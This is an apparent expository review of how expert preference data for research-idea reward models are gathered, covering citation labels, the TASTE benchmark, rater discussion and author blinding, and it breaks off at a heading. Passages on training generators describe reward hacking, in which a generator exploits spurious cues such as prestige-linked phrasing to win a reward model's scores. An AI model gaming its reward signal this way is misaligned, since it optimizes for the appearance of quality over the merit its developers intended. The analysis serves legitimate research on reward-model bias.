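# Choosing and Blinding the Raters Who Supply Research Preference Data

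## How expert judgments become a reward model, and where bias enters

Research preference data record people's judgments of which research ideas, proposals or papers are better than others. A judgment can be a score, such as 7 out of 9 for novelty, or a choice between two proposals. AI developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which gives a new proposal a higher score if the people who made the judgments would probably have liked it. Developers can then use the reward model's scores to train a generator, another model that writes research ideas. They hope to pass on what researchers call research taste, a sense of which ideas deserve the years of work they would take.

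People also favour proposals for reasons that have little to do with merit, such as a famous name on the first page or polished prose. The data record only the verdict, so a reward model learns the effects of merit and of these other causes together. Two of these causes matter most in what follows. Prestige bias is a shift in judgment caused by the standing of the author, institution or research school, apart from the merit of the work. Consensus bias is a preference for what most raters already believe or work on, at the expense of unusual ideas that may be good.

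### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each item a hidden strength, written r, and makes the chance that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the gap between the two strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two items with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 4 therefore means nothing alone, and an influence can do damage only if it raises some items' scores more than others'.

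To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number. They train it on pairs in which a rater chose one item and rejected the other, to reduce the loss −log(logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected))), where r is the model's score. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen item scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Because the model computes its score from the text, it can score proposals that nobody has rated. For the same reason, any feature of the text that tends to appear in chosen items will raise the score, whatever the raters' reasons for choosing them.

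The generator is trained last. It writes several ideas for the same prompt, the reward model scores or ranks them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of idea more likely next time. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes the risk of reward hacking, in which the generator optimizes for spurious correlations in the reward model instead of the behaviour its developers wanted. A bias that would hardly matter in one ranking of ten grant applications can matter a good deal here, because every training step pushes in the same direction.

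### Labels from the existing record

Developers can take their labels from existing scientific records, such as citations, acceptance decisions and the journal that published a paper, or recruit raters to supply them.

For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. Both papers in a pair come from the same subfield and about the same date, and the one with more citations counts as the better. The gap had to be at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count, so a pair with 10 and 2 citations qualified, but one with 100 and 75 did not. About five pairs in six come from physics.

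Their reward model, Scientific Judge, is not a Bradley–Terry scorer. It reads two titles and abstracts with their dates, writes out some reasoning and answers A or B, and training rewards it when the answer matches the citation label. On 1,000 held-out pairs the accuracy of their 30-billion-parameter version rose from 69.7% before training to 82.7% after it, a little above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking. (An answer counted only if the model gave it with the papers in either order.)

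The same group then trained a generator, Scientific Thinker, against a smaller version of the judge. The generator proposes eight follow-up ideas for each published paper. The judge compares all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. After training, a majority vote of three other language models preferred the larger generator's ideas to those of its untrained version for 81.5% of test papers. These models had to choose the idea that would collect more citations, the same question the judge learned to answer. So the figure shows that the generator got better at producing ideas that language models expect to be cited. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas.

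Other papers use the publication record differently. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) weights a generator's reward by the citations of a reference paper. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) draws on publication records. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* extracts research goals and grading rubrics from published papers.

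Citations are appealing because they are free to collect, number in the millions, and reflect the behavior of a whole community rather than the opinions of a small hired panel. Tong and colleagues also found that the skill carries over to peer review, where their larger judge picked the better-reviewed of two conference submissions 88.5% of the time. These pairs were easy, though, because each matched a submission from the top tenth of review scores with one from the bottom tenth, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

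### Why citations carry prestige

Scientific Judge is never shown authors' names, but the people whose citations supplied its labels could see them. Prestige had already influenced those labels years before training began, so hiding names from the model does not remove the bias.

Sociologists of science call the underlying mechanism the Matthew effect. Robert Merton observed in 1968 that "eminent scientists get disproportionately great credit" for contributions comparable to those of unknown colleagues (quoted in *Top performers and top journals*, 2026). The effect is hard to measure because eminent scientists may also write better papers. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) avoided this problem by tracking papers that were already in print when their author became a Howard Hughes Medical Investigator, a prestigious appointment in biomedicine. The appointment could not change the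 content of those papers, yet their citations rose compared with a matched sample. The rise was small and short-lived, and it was larger where the quality of the article was uncertain.

The small size of the effect deserves some weight, but it comes from one further honour given to scientists who already had the standing to win it. The gap in standing between a famous laboratory and an unknown one is presumably larger. The finding about uncertainty is more worrying for research proposals, since nobody has yet done the work that would settle their quality. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) also found preprints more susceptible than journals to the influence of elite researchers, and Tong and colleagues collected their pairs from a preprint site.

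*Citation proximus*, an analysis of 264,436 citation links in US economics, found that close ties in the collaboration network predicted citations best, followed closely by similarity of topic. Prestige mattered mainly for highly cited papers. This matters for the arXiv pairs because they allow small citation gaps. If one paper has 10 citations and the other has 2, a well-connected author's colleagues could have supplied the whole difference. Consensus bias can also enter directly, because a paper on a crowded topic has more potential citers than a paper on a neglected one.

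Tong and colleagues tested for some of this. They built 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer science professor and published in the same quarter and subfield, so that professor's standing cannot explain which paper won. They built another 245 pairs matched closely on topic. Training still improved their two main judges by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points on the ordinary test. The gains may be smaller partly because the author-matched pairs are closer calls, with a minimum gap of 12 citations rather than 32.

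This is good evidence that the judge learned more than who is famous, but prestige may still affect its scores. A judge can tell apart two papers by the same professor and still favour topics and phrasing associated with strong laboratories when it compares papers by different professors. Tong and colleagues concede that their controls cannot remove every bias in citation data.

### Labels from recruited raters

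*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger effort with recruited raters. The researchers wrote to the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 replied. Each received up to five AI-written hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. The researchers then paired hypotheses rated by the same scientist and fitted a reward model to the pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss.

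In biology the model matched scientists' preferences on held-out pairs 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. For comparison, the group notes that two reviewers of conference submissions agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time, though reviewing papers is a different task from rating hypotheses. This method yields less data than citations do. Even if every scientist had supplied all four usable pairs, the total would be about 27,000 for each quality, less than a twentieth of what Tong and colleagues got from citations.

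Smaller projects study fewer raters in more depth. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared AI safety proposals and discussed their disagreements. *TIGER* (2026) fits a separate reward model to each of two PhD researchers.

Recruiting raters lets the developer decide who rates, whether they see authors' names, and what the text looks like. With citations, these conditions are already fixed. But recruited scientists have their own biases. Those in the study by Bao and colleagues preferred ideas that resembled their own work. When deciding what to adopt, they also gave an idea's probability of being true about two and a half times the weight of its novelty, which is roughly how consensus bias appears in an individual rater's judgments.

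### What a rater's score contains

It helps to write a single score as a sum. For rater i and item j:

score(i, j) = merit(j) + prestige(j) + writing(j) + leniency(i) + noise(i, j)

Merit is the part of the score the developer wants. The prestige effect is the part that would change if someone swapped the authors' names without changing the text, and the writing effect is the part that would change if someone polished the prose without changing the idea. Leniency is how generously the rater scores in general, and noise is everything specific to this rater reading this item on this day.

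Expertise does not eliminate the writing effect. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined 5,146 comparisons that clinicians made between medical answers. It attributed 51.7% of the explained preference to length, clarity and completeness, and 48.3% to accuracy and harmlessness. Some of that 51.7% surely reflects merit, since completeness makes an answer better. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a similar result for research ideas. In ten of the 26 pairs in its blind study, a judge reading only the final text ranked an untested rewrite above the version that had actually been carried out.

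The sum is a simplification. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 published experiments on peer review, treats an evaluation as an unknown function of the submission, the author, the reviewer and the review system, plus noise, and warns that these parts come bundled together. Reputation and quality go together often enough that a reviewer who cannot observe quality may reasonably use reputation as a clue. This is the main difficulty with removing prestige, because if reputation is informative, hiding it makes judgments less accurate as well as less biased. How much accuracy is lost is an empirical question.

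Leniency is the easy term to remove. Subtract one rater's score for B from the same rater's score for A:

score(i, A) − score(i, B) = [merit(A) − merit(B)] + [prestige(A) − prestige(B)] + [writing(A) − writing(B)] + [noise(i, A) − noise(i, B)]

When the same rater scores both A and B, the rater's leniency cancels out of the difference between the scores. Suppose a generous rater gives A an 8 and B a 7, while a strict one gives them 5 and 4. Both put A one point ahead. Had the generous rater seen only B and the strict rater only A, B would have beaten A by 7 to 5. Bao and colleagues avoid this problem by forming each pair from one scientist's scores. Pairing this way does not remove differences in how widely raters spread their scores, and these differences affect training when the loss depends on the size of the gap, as Bao and colleagues' loss does.

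The subtraction removes anything the two items share. Matching papers by subfield and date removes the effects of field and year on citation counts. Two papers from the same professor have roughly equal prestige terms, which is why the author-matched test was informative. In the training pairs the authors differ, so the prestige terms don't cancel.

### Adding raters

Noise shrinks as raters accumulate. If each rater's noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1, the average over n raters has noise of 1/√n. A shared bias, meaning an error that most raters make in the same direction, does not shrink at all, because averaging a hundred copies of the same error returns the error. Suppose every rater adds 0.3 to a proposal from a famous laboratory:

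| Raters | Noise in the average | Shared prestige effect | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With one rater, the prestige effect is lost in the noise. With eleven, the two are about equal. Going from 1 rater to 100 cuts the noise to 0.1, but the prestige effect stays at 0.3, so adding another 9,900 raters barely reduces the total error.

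Bao and colleagues derive the same result for a field that pools many studies, and add that extra observations stop helping sooner when some of the noise is common to everyone. If a fifth of the error variance is common, even a million observations give only as much information as five independent ones. Raters who trained in the same departments and read the same papers may well share errors in this way. Raters' preference for ideas like their own has a similar effect. It partly cancels out when raters are spread over many topics, but adds up to consensus bias when they come from the dominant topic.

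If the reward model reproduces the 0.3 as a difference in reward, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the prestigious proposal about a 57% chance of beating an equally good one (logistic(0.3) ≈ 0.57). That figure holds if the data keep each rater's individual choice. If the developer instead averages 100 raters and stores only which proposal came out ahead, the prestigious one wins about 98% of the time, because averaging removes most of the noise but leaves the bias.

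Training a generator on a judge's verdicts repeatedly applies the judge's bias. Suppose eight equally good ideas compete in a tournament, and one carries a cue that adds 0.3 to its score. If the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, that idea wins 57% of its comparisons on average and each of the others wins 49%, so the update favours the cue. If the cue is a famous author, the generator can't acquire it directly but can learn the subjects and phrasing associated with such authors.

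People who collect research preference data therefore disagree mostly about how to reduce the biases raters share without losing too much information about merit. Some would recruit experienced experts, while others would look to junior researchers or people from neighbouring fields. Some would hide who wrote each proposal and rewrite them all in one plain style, while others think this discards useful information. They also disagree about whether to give more weight to raters with a good track record, and whether to pool everyone into one score or model each rater separately.

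## The case for experienced experts who discuss their disagreements

People who favour experienced experts see noise as the main fault in expert ratings. A rater skims a paragraph, or doesn't know that another group published the idea last year, and the score has little to do with merit. When only a few people rate each proposal, errors like these can easily outweigh a modest prestige effect, so a developer who starts with prestige may be working on the smaller problem.

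Averaging over more raters would reduce the noise, but few people know a narrow field well enough to rate its proposals. Averaging also wastes what individual raters know. Suppose four people rate a proposal and only one of them knows that it repeats published work. Her low score pulls the average down by a quarter of the gap between her score and the others', while a short conversation could change all four scores. So the recommendation is to hire a few experienced people and have them compare notes before they settle on a score.

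The best evidence for this view comes from TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), a benchmark that Baig and colleagues published in August 2026. Its questions test whether a model can identify which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred.

### How TASTE collects judgments

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They run to roughly 280 words each and share one format. None has a human author whose name could sway a rater. Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, from a fellowship programme (MATS) and a research centre (Constellation). Four of them rated the proposals for each question, as follows:

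1. Each rater works alone and scores the three proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time, experienced researcher). Raters also rank the proposals, with ties allowed, write comments, and report weak, medium or strong confidence for that question. They have 90 minutes for five questions.
2. The four raters split into two pairs, and each pair talks through its disagreements, with 60 minutes for five questions.
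3. Each rater revises his or her own scores and confidence. Partners do not have to agree.
4. Baig and colleagues then filter the results. They keep a pair of proposals if one rater reported strong confidence on both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That rater's preference becomes the label.

Much of this approach comes from older methods for questioning experts. In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, experts answer privately, receive feedback on the group's answers, and answer again, without meeting. TASTE keeps the private first answer and the revision but lets raters talk to each other directly. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is closer to TASTE, because its experts discuss their first answers before giving second ones privately.

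TASTE also follows Navajas and colleagues (2018) in keeping discussion groups small and separate. They asked a large crowd general-knowledge questions and found that averaging the answers of a few small groups that had debated the questions was more accurate than averaging everyone's individual answers. They could measure accuracy because their questions had known answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Research proposals have no answer key, so Baig and colleagues measure agreement instead.

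### What discussion and confidence changed

To measure held-out agreement, they compared each rater's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two raters in the other pair, who had taken no part in the discussion. Guessing would give 50%.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
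| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All labels | 53% | 49% |

These experienced researchers' solo judgments agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement over all labels was 49% afterward. Without discussion, agreement on labels given with strong confidence was 59%. Agreement was clearly above chance only for labels that combined discussion with strong confidence, at 68%.

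Baig and colleagues also checked whether a partner's opinion would have been enough without discussion. They averaged each strongly confident solo score with the partner's solo score and got 57% agreement, no better than before. So discussion seems to add something that the two scores lack.

These differences are based on small samples. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons and the 59% from 70, so the nine-point gain is only about one standard error. Encouragingly, all seven raters who gave strong-confidence labels after discussion agreed with outsiders more often than they had in their solo ratings. But one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that researcher's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%.

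Discussion also gave raters extra time with the proposals. A reader of Baig and colleagues' announcement calculated that reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. TASTE has no group that spent the extra hour rereading alone, so part of the gain may come from the added time rather than the discussion. It also has no group of inexperienced raters, so it offers no direct evidence that experience matters.

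Requiring a score gap of two points raised agreement further, from 68% to 83% for proposals written for the same question, though only 18 comparisons remained. Most usable pairs, however, compared proposals for different questions, and often no outside rater had scored both. For these cross-question pairs, Baig and colleagues drew one outside rater's score for each proposal and compared the two scores. Agreement was 64% without the two-point requirement and 79% with it.

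The filters left 166 pairs, and a single proposal appeared in 40 of them. After a cap of ten appearances per proposal, 92 pairs remained, and outside raters agreed with an estimated 77% of the labels. The estimate depends somewhat on which pairs survive:

- When Baig and colleagues chose at random which surplus pairs to drop, it ranged from 70% to 82%.
- Without the four most frequent proposals, it was about 70%.
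- On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, it was 83%.

The best language model they tested matched 60% of the labels.

If the ratings took their scheduled times, they required about 90 hours of researchers' work, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final set. At that rate, nobody will collect hundreds of thousands of pairs this way, as Tong and colleagues did from citations. Baig and colleagues think TASTE is most immediately useful as a test for models that developers train by other means.

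### Why the raters disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by main cause:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% |
| One rater did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
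| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text, missing knowledge and doubts about the question make up 37% of the cases. These are the errors to expect if the argument from noise is right, and a conversation can fix most of them. Differences in expectations and in weights make up 44%. Two people can understand each other and still disagree about whether a technique will generalize, and only the experiment can show who is right.

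One discussion they summarize shows both kinds of disagreement. A researcher had ranked a proposal first because it was the simplest and most basic step, but admitted that she hadn't seen relevant papers. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and cited a finding that favoured a rival proposal. She then gave the two proposals the same score but still ranked her favourite first, and her partner kept his order too.

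Boudreau argues that reviewers near the frontier of knowledge notice different things because their training differs in small ways, and that their disagreement therefore "need not reflect noise or bias". If he is right, a method that treats every disagreement as an error discards information. Baig and colleagues advise giving future raters proposals from their narrower areas of expertise. That should reduce misreadings and missing knowledge, but it also means that people who already work on a topic would judge it.

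### Agreement is not accuracy

How much does a rise in agreement say about accuracy? Suppose one of two proposals really is better. A label picks it with probability a, an outside rater picks it with probability c, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

A = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c), which rearranges to 2A − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2c − 1)

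If labels and outside raters are equally accurate, 53% agreement means each is right 62% of the time, and 68% agreement means each is right 80% of the time. On these assumptions, discussion and filtering greatly improved accuracy, which is the best argument for the method.

The formula also suggests that the labels did not improve by themselves. An outside rater who is right 62% of the time agrees with a perfect label only 62% of the time. To reach 68%, the outside raters must have done better on the selected pairs too, and the likeliest reason is that a pair which leaves one researcher strongly confident is easier for everybody. (With samples this small, the 53% could be a few points too low, which would weaken the inference.)

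The assumption of independent errors matters even more. Suppose two proposals are equally good, but one is on a fashionable topic, so each rater chooses it 80% of the time. Two such raters agree 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Raters who are usually right about merit could also agree 68% of the time, so agreement alone can't distinguish them from raters who share a bias and whose choices carry no information about merit. Schemes that weight raters by their agreement with others have the same weakness.

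Filtering makes this worse for unusual ideas. The strong-confidence filter kept about a fifth of the comparisons made after discussion and dropped those over which an experienced researcher hesitated. The dropped comparisons are likely to include unusual ideas that may be good, because one rater expects such an idea to work, another doesn't, and a third has no basis for a view. A reward model trained only on the remaining comparisons would have few examples of these ideas.

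The two-point gap also has a drawback. Of the 50 proposals in the final benchmark, only eight got a 4 or a 5 from the rater whose label counts, so most pairs compare a weak proposal with a middling or good one. Boudreau concludes from his review of experiments that peer review is more reliable at screening out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. Labels that pass the gap filter draw on that more reliable judgment and can teach a reward model to reject poor proposals, but they provide little information about which of two promising ones to fund.

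### What reviewers do when they see other scores

Discussion might also make reviewers more cautious and so change which proposals win. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded*, tested part of this in two grant competitions at a US medical school, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. Reviewers scored proposals without knowing who had written them. They then saw an invented range of scores, presented as coming from other reviewers, and could change their own.

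Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own lowered theirs by 0.76 points on average, compared with reviewers who saw scores in line with theirs. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. The scales ran from 1 to 8 in one competition and from 1 to 9 in the other.

This comparison probably overstates the asymmetry. Reviewers who had given very high scores could hardly see higher ones, so those who saw low scores were mostly generous scorers with more room to lower their own. Among reviewers with middling scores, who could see either higher or lower ones, the drop was 0.63 and the rise 0.56, which is almost symmetrical. The gap widened again, to 0.91 against 0.51, when the analysis compared the same reviewer's behaviour across proposals.

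In the 160 cases where the made-up range happened to contain the true average of the other reviewers' scores, 40 reviewers lowered their score, 14 raised it and 106 left it alone. If these revised scores had decided the awards, four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other would have lost their place. Scores also moved closer together, so the revision would improve a measure of agreement.

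The reviewers' comments suggest why. Those who saw lower scores wrote more about the proposal itself and looked for flaws they had missed, while those who saw higher scores wrote more often that they trusted their own judgment. Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing scores favours proposals with few weaknesses over proposals with great strengths. They did not measure how risky the projects were or how they turned out, so it is an inference that lower scores lead to more conservative funding. Their reviewers also saw only scores, whereas TASTE's raters heard reasons, and a bad reason is easier to reject than a bad score.

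Real review panels do exchange reasons, and the results are not reassuring. *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion*, which compared panels that met by teleconference and face to face, found that discussion often worsened the scores reviewers had given proposals before the meeting. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes panel members' scores in US National Institutes of Health (NIH) meetings as anchored to those that the few assigned reviewers announce in public.

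Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Discussion raised agreement within each panel to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, cite three controlled experiments on grant review in which agreement across panels also fell after discussion. TASTE's labels of weak and medium confidence also agreed less with outsiders after discussion than before.

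Rastogi and colleagues ran a trial at a 2022 conference on artificial intelligence to test whether reviewers defer to status. They randomly assigned papers and reviewers to online discussions where reviewers either could or could not see each other's names. Among papers with both senior and junior reviewers, a senior reviewer's original score was closest to the final decision in 50% of cases when names were visible and 40% when they were hidden. The trial does not show which decisions were better, and senior reviewers may often have the better argument. Another randomized trial they cite found no evidence that reviewers follow whoever speaks first.

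People who collect preference data can act on this result easily. TASTE's raters talked to each other directly, and their experience ranged from six months to four years. A developer could hold the same discussions anonymously and in writing, as Delphi does, which would remove one way a rater's standing could affect the labels.

### What outside raters can rule out

Defenders of TASTE can reply that Baig and colleagues checked each label against raters who had not heard the discussion, rather than measuring agreement between the discussion partners. If the partners had only drifted toward each other, as the NIH panels did, they would have agreed more with each other but not with the outside raters. Agreement with the outside raters did rise for the strong-confidence labels, so, small samples aside, those labels are more than a compromise between two people.

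The confidence filter can also keep a confident dissenter's judgments in the data, because it selects pairs by one rater's confidence, regardless of how many others agree. In 16 of the 92 final pairs, most of the outside scores contradicted the label.

There is some evidence against a conservative tilt. Baig and colleagues had five language models judge which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more tractable, meaning easier for a small team to finish. The researchers tended to prefer the more novel proposal, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51, and the less tractable one, with correlations between −0.29 and −0.42. A preference for safe projects would produce the opposite pattern. However, the novelty scores come from language models, and nobody compared the labels with the same raters' solo judgments, so discussion may still have moved scores toward safer proposals.

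Outside raters cannot detect an error they share with the people they are checking. All ten researchers came from two organizations in one small field and followed the same written guide, with instructions to concentrate on preferences that an experienced researcher in the area would agree with. This reduces noise but also favors consensus. The labels also reflect the taste of few people, since two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 and four supplied none.

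Before any rating began, Baig and colleagues selected model-written proposals partly by their similarity to existing human proposals. They say this raised quality and reduced novelty compared with the human work, so a very unusual idea had little chance of reaching a rater.

Raters from another community could expose part of a shared bias, since they are less likely to hold the same assumptions. Results from the proposed experiments could expose more of it, but TASTE doesn't include any. An easier check is already possible. The dataset has both the solo and the revised scores for all 135 proposals, so anyone with access could test whether discussion lowered the scores of the most novel ones.

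## Hiding who wrote the proposal

A language model wrote every proposal in TASTE, so the raters had no famous names to react to. Anyone who collects judgments of proposals by real researchers has to decide whether to blind the raters to authorship, which means removing names, affiliations and other clues to who wrote a proposal before raters see it. Journals and conferences have argued over this choice for decades. They call review single-blind when reviewers know the authors' names but authors don't know the reviewers', and double-blind when neither knows the other's.

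Supporters of blinding point out that adding raters or letting them discuss the proposals does not remove a prestige bias they share. Hiding authors' names takes away the main cause of that bias, and it takes little work when authors leave their names off the text from the start.

### Why deleting the names afterward fails

Deleting the writers' names from the training data after raters have seen them would leave the reward model in the same position as Scientific Judge. That model never saw names, but it learned from labels that prestige had already influenced.

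A formula from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, helps explain what goes wrong. Write π for an author's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, π̄ for the average reputation of all authors, and γ for how strongly raters respond to a reputation they can see. Compared with a blind rating, showing the name changes the rating by

γ × (π − π̄)

Authors above the average gain and authors below it lose. A reward model that reads only the text can't see π, but training pushes its score toward the average label for texts of that kind:

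score(text) = merit(text) + γ × (average π of authors who write such texts − π̄)

If raters saw the authors' names, deleting the names before training removes the reputation bias from the model's scores only if the text carries no information about the author's reputation. Suppose raters score proposals from famous laboratories 0.3 too high, in units of one rater's noise, and famous laboratories write 80% of the proposals that need a large computing cluster and 20% of the rest. With the names deleted, the model learns to score cluster proposals 0.18 higher than equally good proposals without a cluster (0.3 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2). An unknown author who proposes a cluster experiment gets this unearned bonus, and a generator trained against the model learns to propose cluster experiments. If the raters had never known the names, the labels would not contain the bonus.

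Deleting the names can be worse than leaving them in, because a model that reads the names can learn to attribute the 0.3 to the name and score the cluster without it. The developer can then put the same placeholder on every proposal at scoring time. This is the standard statistical adjustment for a known confounder, and it may be the best option when raters have already seen the names. But a neural network may not separate the two effects cleanly.

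Language models also respond to prestige without any such training. Zhao and colleagues had five recent models rate 600 conference submissions several times each, changing only a one-line description of the author. In four of the five, ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale when the description changed from a little-known researcher to a senior one with over 100,000 citations. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave lower quality scores to papers attributed to low-prestige universities in every field they tested. The model also recognized who had really written six of the study's ten papers, which had circulated before publication, until the researchers altered the titles and abstracts.

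### What a visible name does to a rating

Boudreau counts about 18 randomized studies of blinding, roughly three times as many as for the average alternative reform of peer review. He sees no serious doubt that visible names change judgments, though the size of the effect varies a great deal.

The best-known computer science experiment on hiding authorship is described in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017). WSDM, a data-mining conference, randomly split its reviewers into two equal groups and gave every paper two reviewers who saw names and affiliations and two who did not. Seeing a famous author's name multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, seeing a top university by 1.58, and seeing a top company by 2.10. A paper with an even chance of a positive review would rise to a 62% chance with a famous author and 68% with a top company.

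In the units of the cluster example, these multipliers amount to a push of 0.25 to 0.41 times one reviewer's noise, if a reviewer recommends a paper whenever merit, prestige and noise add up to more than a threshold and the noise follows a logistic distribution. A push of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable guess for a conference like this one.

Before writing reviews, WSDM reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read. Those who saw authors' names bid on 22% fewer papers and favored those from top universities and companies. A developer who lets raters pick their own proposals should therefore hide the names on the list they pick from.

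Bidding also makes the result harder to interpret. A reviewer who bid on a paper because she admired the author's earlier work may differ from one who bid because of the title, so the two groups were not quite comparable. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have also raised concerns about the design.

Experiments with one manuscript avoid some of this, since every reviewer judges the same text. Huber and colleagues (2022), whose study Boudreau describes, invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith had written with Inoua, then an early-career researcher. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. Among those who returned a review, the share recommending acceptance or minor revision was:

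- 58.8% with Smith's name
- 23.6% with no name
- 9.9% with Inoua's name

People also accepted the invitation at different rates depending on the name, so the three groups may not be alike, but the gap is still very large. Okike and colleagues (2016) ran a similar test with a made-up study of communication in operating rooms, which they attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. According to Tomkins and colleagues, the 119 reviewers who responded were significantly more favourable when they could see those names.

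An older and more notorious study provides weaker evidence. Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published articles to the journals that had printed them, using invented author names and obscure institutions. Editors and reviewers recognized three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names for comparison, so the rejections may be due as much to unreliable reviewing as to lost prestige.

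### Experiments with short texts and proposals

Laureates and complete papers are some way from the material in a preference dataset. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, comes closer. The experiment took place at a computational neuroscience conference whose reviewers read a 300-word description and a two-page summary, never the full paper. Uchida randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see names or not, and assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers of each kind. Average scores, from 1 to 10, were as follows:

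| Applicant | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| Top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| Lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Hiding names cut the student gap from 0.53 to 0.18. It also cut the institution gap from 0.79 to 0.54, though that drop could be due to chance. The remaining 0.54 may reflect better work from the top institutions rather than a failure of blinding, and a reward model should learn that difference in quality. If the conference had used only the scores given with names, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to get in, compared with one point using only blind scores.

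In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) had 112 reviewers score 530 abstracts of about 600 words for a conference on decision making. When names were visible, each step up in the coauthors' average seniority added about 0.19 standard deviations to the score. This effect nearly disappeared when names were hidden. But reviewers who saw names also favoured first authors who were PhD students, the reverse of what Uchida found. Boudreau warns that such patterns rarely repeat across studies, partly because seniority, institution and nationality tend to go together in real authors.

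The main evidence from actual research proposals is *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021). The study used 1,200 NIH applications: 400 from Black investigators, 400 from White investigators matched on earlier scores and other features, and 400 from White investigators drawn at random. Three reviewers read each application in its original form, and three read a version without names and institutions. NIH scores run from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

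Removing identities barely changed the average score for Black investigators, which went from 4.13 to 4.17 (higher is worse). Average scores worsened from 3.89 to 4.05 for the matched White group and from 3.76 to 4.01 for the random White group. The racial gap fell by about half in both comparisons, but the planned test on the matched groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

Race itself seems to explain little of this. Blinded reviewers were far more likely to mistake Black investigators for White ones, yet Black investigators' scores did not improve. Nakamura and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that established researchers, who are more often White, lost the advantage of their reputation and institution. The other is that their applications no longer made sense, because they had written them for readers who would know who they were. For example, a leader in some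 technique may rely on their name instead of giving the methodological details.

If the halo explains the drop, the blind scores are better labels, but if the missing context explains it, blinding lowers a proposal's score for something its author would have fixed with notice. Developers can avoid most of the second problem by telling authors in advance that readers won't know who wrote the proposals. This also saves labour, since redacting and checking the NIH applications took between 4 and 12 hours each, or at least 4,800 hours for the whole set.

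### Whether hidden names make raters harsher

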